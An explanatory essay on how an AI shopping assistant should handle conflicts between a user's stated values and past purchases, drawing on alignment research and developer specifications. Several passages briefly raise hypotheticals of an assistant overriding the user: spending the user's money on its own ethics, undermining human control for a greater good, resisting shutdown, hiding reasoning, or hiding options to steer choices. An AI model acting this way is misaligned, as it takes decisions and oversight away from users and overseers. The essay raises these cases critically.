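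Copying behavior can also make lapses permanent. Suppose the egg buyer does their own shopping and picks caged eggs in 80% of weeks, which leaves about ten cage-free cartons a year. An assistant that always reorders the most common choice would buy no cage-free cartons. After a year, all 52 of the latest purchases would be caged eggs, and the evidence that the user sometimes chose differently would be a year old.

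Some of the obstacles behind a user's past purchases, such as fatigue and lack of time, disappear when software does the shopping. What the user bought while tired and short of time is therefore a poor guide to what they would want an assistant to buy.

### The case for acting on what the user buys

The price is one obstacle that an assistant can't remove. Criticizing cages is free, and acting on the criticism spends the user's money.

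The user may also have praised fair-trade coffee, organic milk and seven other products, each of which would add $2 to the weekly shop. Buying all ten products would add $1,040 a year. A person can sincerely hold ten opinions without being able to afford to act on them all, and never has to choose among them in conversation. Purchases come out of a single budget, so they reflect tradeoffs that the opinions leave out.

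The user has authority over their money as well as their aims. If the assistant keeps buying the $3 carton, the user can still switch, or give the $104 saved to an animal charity. If it buys the $5 carton without asking, it makes a spending decision that belongs to the user. A hen's days in a cage can't be undone either, but an assistant that spent more for the hens' sake than the user was willing to pay would be acting on its own ethics rather than the user's.

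The argument for following a user's statements is most convincing where doing so barely inconveniences the user, such as showing cage-free eggs next to the usual ones, while the argument for following their behavior is most convincing where money is involved. An assistant could therefore use the user's words to help decide what to show them, and their past purchases to decide what to buy without asking. A direct instruction such as "never buy caged eggs" would override both.

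### Answering to a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't take a person's preferences as its final target. Preferences change, so the assistant would have to choose between those a person has now, those they would have with better information, and those they will have next year. It could resolve some of these conflicts by favoring the better-informed preferences. But people's preferences also change without their learning anything new, for example when they adopt a different way of life or get used to having few options. In those cases, the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones.

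They propose that an assistant should instead meet the standards that fit its role, much as we judge an accountant by the standards of accounting. It would still learn what each user prefers, but as information it needs for the job. They suggest that a good assistant

- doesn't assume it knows what a person wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another
- recognizes that some choices are hard, and helps the person make an informed decision instead of pretending to know the best option
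- respects the values behind a person's requests, which can take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values change without manipulating them
- respects other people's values too, and may refuse to help harm them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some training already works this way. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally wanted it.

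They also accept that learned preferences can be good enough in narrow settings such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to weigh quality against cost. But they limit this to decisions without sharp practical or moral dilemmas, which includes most of the egg buyer's groceries but possibly not the eggs.

The assistant's role doesn't determine which eggs to buy, because "respect the user's values" leaves open whether the remark or the purchases better express those values. The standard does rule out some conduct, such as silently switching cartons based on a guess. It offers more guidance on how to handle the conflict than on how to resolve it.

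Another difficulty is that companies currently write the standard, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should decide it collectively. A grocery chain, for example, might think that a good assistant recommends the more expensive carton. Written standards can also be vague. Edelman and colleagues, who include Zhi-Xuan, criticize developers for relying on plain-text principles without saying what a value is, which leaves a model to interpret them. They would prefer structured descriptions that record why a person holds a value, but acknowledge that this approach is still mostly theoretical. Researchers haven't settled what a value is either. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on Zhi-Xuan's critique, reviewed 94 papers and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead.

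A third objection is that obedience may be safer. In a forum discussion of *Claude's new constitution*, one commenter reported that some people prefer OpenAI's strategy, summarized there as making models obey orders, to Anthropic's. They worry that a model with long-term goals could decide to undermine human control for the greater good. On a very small scale, an assistant that cared about hens might find reasons to spend the user's money on them. But the egg buyer has given no order about cages. The closest is "Get my usual groceries," and an assistant can obey that while still mentioning the other carton.

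### What developers' rules say

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's long published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave. It lists five things for a model to consider when someone gives it a task. The right-hand column applies them to the eggs.

| Consideration | For the egg buyer |
|---|---|
| Immediate desires, read neither too literally nor too liberally | A full basket, without surprise changes |
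| Final goals behind the request | Feeding the household, perhaps without supporting cages |
| Unstated standards | Staying near the usual total |
| Autonomy | The user decides which eggs to buy |
| Long-term wellbeing | Not running short of money, or regretting the purchase |

The model has to balance the five considerations, which are not in order of priority. Askell and colleagues warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell the model to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. They add that people commonly find moralizing and paternalism disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should respect the user's wishes. Similarly, an assistant asked to buy eggs from caged hens would mention the cages once and then buy the eggs the user chose.

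A store that builds its shopping assistant on Claude can also restrict what the assistant discusses if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. Askell and colleagues give the example of an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A grocery chain might similarly try to keep its assistant from discussing how farms treat hens. Stores can't override certain protections for users, but what a user learns about which eggs are kinder could still depend on who runs the app.

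OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it has revised substantially since 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order of authority in the February 2025 version: OpenAI's platform rules, the developer, the user, default guidelines, and finally untrusted text such as a web page. A user's instruction about eggs therefore outranks a default, and a "happy hens" label has no authority. In that version, OpenAI also told models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and not to steer users toward the model's own agenda. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes it as balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm. More recently, *Our approach to the Model Spec* argued that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can challenge it.

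Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that Microsoft's 37-page draft code focuses on human control and will guide the company's models from 2027. The code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*. Applied to groceries, the ban on hidden reasoning means an assistant that bought $5 eggs because of something the user said in a chat about recipes should tell the user so. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Similarly, if a user has said "only cage-free" and the store has run out, the assistant should leave eggs out of the basket.

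### When is a question worth asking?

"Ask when a request is ambiguous" is good advice, but almost every grocery order is ambiguous about something. A question is worth asking if it prevents more loss than it causes. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss to the user if it is, *k* the chance that the user won't catch and reverse the mistake, and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the assistant should ask when

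*p* × *k* × *L* > *c*.

In the earlier worked example, one purchase of caged eggs and one remark about cages left a 10% chance that the user's *W* was $3. If cage-free eggs cost $2 more, the assistant's best guess is to buy the caged ones. If *W* is $3, the user loses $1 of value per carton. People don't return eggs, so *k* is 1. Suppose the question takes 20 seconds and the user values their time at $18 an hour, which makes *c* 10 cents. Asking about a single carton saves 10 cents on average and costs 10 cents, so it is barely worth doing. Asking once about a year of weekly cartons saves $5.20 on average and still costs 10 cents.

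Suppose the same user asks for a new sofa. They have said they don't want leather in the house, but their last two sofas were leather. The assistant finds a leather one for $5,000, made to order with no returns. If the assistant buys it and the user meant what they said, they will give the sofa away and lose the full $5,000. Asking first whether they would accept leather costs only $1.50 of the user's time, even if they need five minutes to think about it.

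| Decision | Expected loss if the guess is wrong (*k* × *L*) | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carton of eggs | $1 | $0.10 | 10% |
| A year of cartons | $52 | $0.10 | 0.2% |
| Sofa, no returns | $5,000 | $1.50 | 0.03% |
| Sofa, with free cancellation that 95% of unhappy buyers use in time | $250 | $1.50 | 0.6% |

No assistant can be 99.97% sure what someone wants from a few remarks and two old sofas, so it should always ask before ordering the sofa that can't be returned. If cancellation is free, the assistant can go ahead with less certainty, but even a little doubt is normally enough reason to ask. For eggs, how long the answer will apply matters more than the price of a carton, so the assistant should ask once about a standing choice instead of asking every week.

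The formula overstates the value of asking, because people don't always mean their answers. If 5% of answers are wrong, and those mistakes cost as much as the assistant's own, asking reduces the chance of error from 10% to 5%. The question about a year of eggs is then worth $2.60 instead of $5.20, and it would be worth nothing if 10% of answers were wrong.

Thirty 20-second questions would also take ten minutes, and the user would start answering without thinking, so an assistant could rank its doubts by *p* × *k* × *L* and raise only the top one or two. Some users would even pay to avoid the question, as the fundraising experiment with the "do not disturb" box suggests, and for them *c* is much more than 10 cents. An assistant that doesn't ask can still show its choice, for example by listing "Eggs, caged, $3" with a button to swap them for cage-free ones at $5.

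The loss *L* in this calculation includes harm to hens only to the extent that the user cares about it. Someone who thinks hens matter in their own right would set *L* higher, so the assistant would ask more often. That seems defensible because asking leaves the decision with the user. Using the higher *L* to decide what to buy seems much less defensible.

### How to ask

Compare three ways of raising the subject:

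1. "You said you care about hens, but you keep buying caged eggs. Would you like to fix that?"
2. "Would you like to save $104 a year by sticking with your usual eggs?"
3. "Your usual eggs cost $3 and come from caged hens. Cage-free ones cost $5. Which should I buy from now on?"

The first presents the purchases as a fault with the words "but," "keep" and "fix." The second steers the other way by mentioning only the money. The third gives the price and the hens' conditions for both cartons and leaves room for either answer.

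The third question leaves out the user's remark. This makes it less embarrassing but also less useful for learning what the user endorses, since the user may not notice the conflict. The assistant could add a neutral reason, such as "I'm checking because you mentioned cages last month." Some users will find that helpful and others unsettling, so it makes sense to show the reason only when the user taps "Why are you asking?"

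The units in a question can also influence the answer. Switching costs $2 a carton and spares one hen about fifteen days in a cage. At one carton a week, that comes to $104 a year and spares about two hens a full year each. Switching looks like a bargain if the question gives the cost per carton and the benefit per year, and extravagant if it gives the cost per year and the benefit per carton. A fair question gives both per carton or both per year.

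Developers can test whether a question steers users by randomly giving similar users different wordings of it. If 60% choose cage-free eggs after one version and 30% after another, many of the answers reflect the wording. The assistant should also offer the option "Don't ask me about this again," and should not raise the subject through a kitchen speaker while guests are in the room.

### Changing the values it measures

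Even a neutral question can change what a person wants. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that people form many preferences while answering questions and making choices. They cite evidence that answers depend on whether a researcher asks people to choose, rate or price their options, and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation." Research also suggests that people often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak.

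This makes it hard for an assistant to check its own work. Suppose the egg buyer barely cares which carton they get, and the assistant talks them into the $5 one. A month later they say they are glad they switched. But they might have been just as glad if it had talked them into keeping the $3 eggs. Their satisfaction is then partly a result of the assistant's influence, so it can't show that the influence was justified.

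Kanwal and Tran propose making AI's influence on people's preferences the central problem of alignment. They want AI systems to keep changes in those preferences coherent, grounded in evidence, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. Monitoring for manipulation is a good idea, but an assistant that managed how a user's values developed would have far more power over the user than one that bought the wrong groceries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in a person's values from illegitimate ones.

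Openness is a more modest safeguard. The assistant is probably manipulating the user if its method works only when hidden. This test allows it to give the price and the farming conditions, but not to put the caged eggs three screens down so that the user gives up looking for them, even if the user once said they opposed cages. The assistant could also leave the egg line blank every few months and let the user choose, which would provide some evidence that didn't come from its own defaults.

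### What young adults wanted from a news feed

Social media companies have faced a similar conflict for years, because people often click on posts they say they don't want. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 what should happen when clicks and stated preferences conflict.

The participants first spent a minute scrolling through eight real Facebook posts and reacting as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but didn't react to them significantly more often. Everyone in the final sample had reacted to low-quality news and then given that kind of content no more than one coin. The researchers had excluded four people who didn't show this gap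 between reactions and coins, so the study can't show how common the gap is.

In interviews, each participant built a feed for one of three fictional users, such as an 18-year-old with no settled politics. The researchers used fictional users so that participants wouldn't feel judged on their own habits. Participants most often wanted the feed to be balanced and accurate. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds were even less similar to an engagement-ranked feed than randomly ordered feeds were. Most preferred their own feed, but they had built it themselves, and the alternative wasn't tailored to anyone.

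Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement-driven feed. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company's goal is to keep people on the site. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but couldn't tell which sources were reliable. A shopper who wants humane eggs and trusts the picture of a meadow on the carton has the same problem. They need to know which eggs come from caged hens, so asking them what they value won't help.

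The participants asked for ways to state their preferences at the start and adjust them later, controls that weren't buried in settings, and explanations of why they saw each post. One proposed a slider for how varied the feed should be, and others wanted to switch between algorithms. One participant said a feed shouldn't necessarily tell people what is right or wrong, and another expected people's wishes to vary from day to day.

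This is weak evidence for following stated values with groceries, because participants gave up neither money nor fun by making a fictional teenager's feed more accurate. Asking them to act as designers may also have led them to say what a feed ought to do, as citizens, rather than what they wanted as consumers. The study is better evidence that people want to see and change the rules that software applies to them. The participants who were most satisfied with their own feeds were also those who felt in control of them. That favors a default the user can see and change, provided the control is easy to find. The German electricity trial showed that even a visible default can determine what most people buy.

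### Keeping a record of lapses

An assistant can notice a conflict only by comparing what a user says with what they buy. A remark about hens in the chat log and egg orders in the store's records are not very sensitive separately, but together they can become a new fact about the user: "opposes cages, has bought caged eggs 52 times." The same method could produce a list of every ideal the user has failed to live up to.

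That list could harm the user if other people saw it. Anyone who shares the account might read it. A user who works for an animal charity could lose their job if their employer found it. Advertisers could use it to sell to people who feel guilty, and Instacart has already begun testing ads in its assistant. If a user honestly reported a *W* of $2.50 and a store learned of it, the store could raise that user's cage-free premium from $2 to $2.50.

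An assistant doesn't need most of this information once the user has made a decision. It can record "buy cage-free if the premium is under $1" without storing the remark, the count of past purchases or the judgment that they conflict. It can check for conflicts when it plans an order and then discard the result. The user should be able to read and delete whatever the assistant stores, and the assistant shouldn't pass it to the store where the user shops. Remarks should also expire, because a comment from three years ago is poor evidence of what someone wants this week.

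An assistant that deletes this information can't later explain why it buys cage-free eggs or tell when the reason no longer applies. Saving a short reason in the user's own words, such as "I don't want to pay for cages," would solve most of that problem. This records what the user decided without counting the times they did something else.
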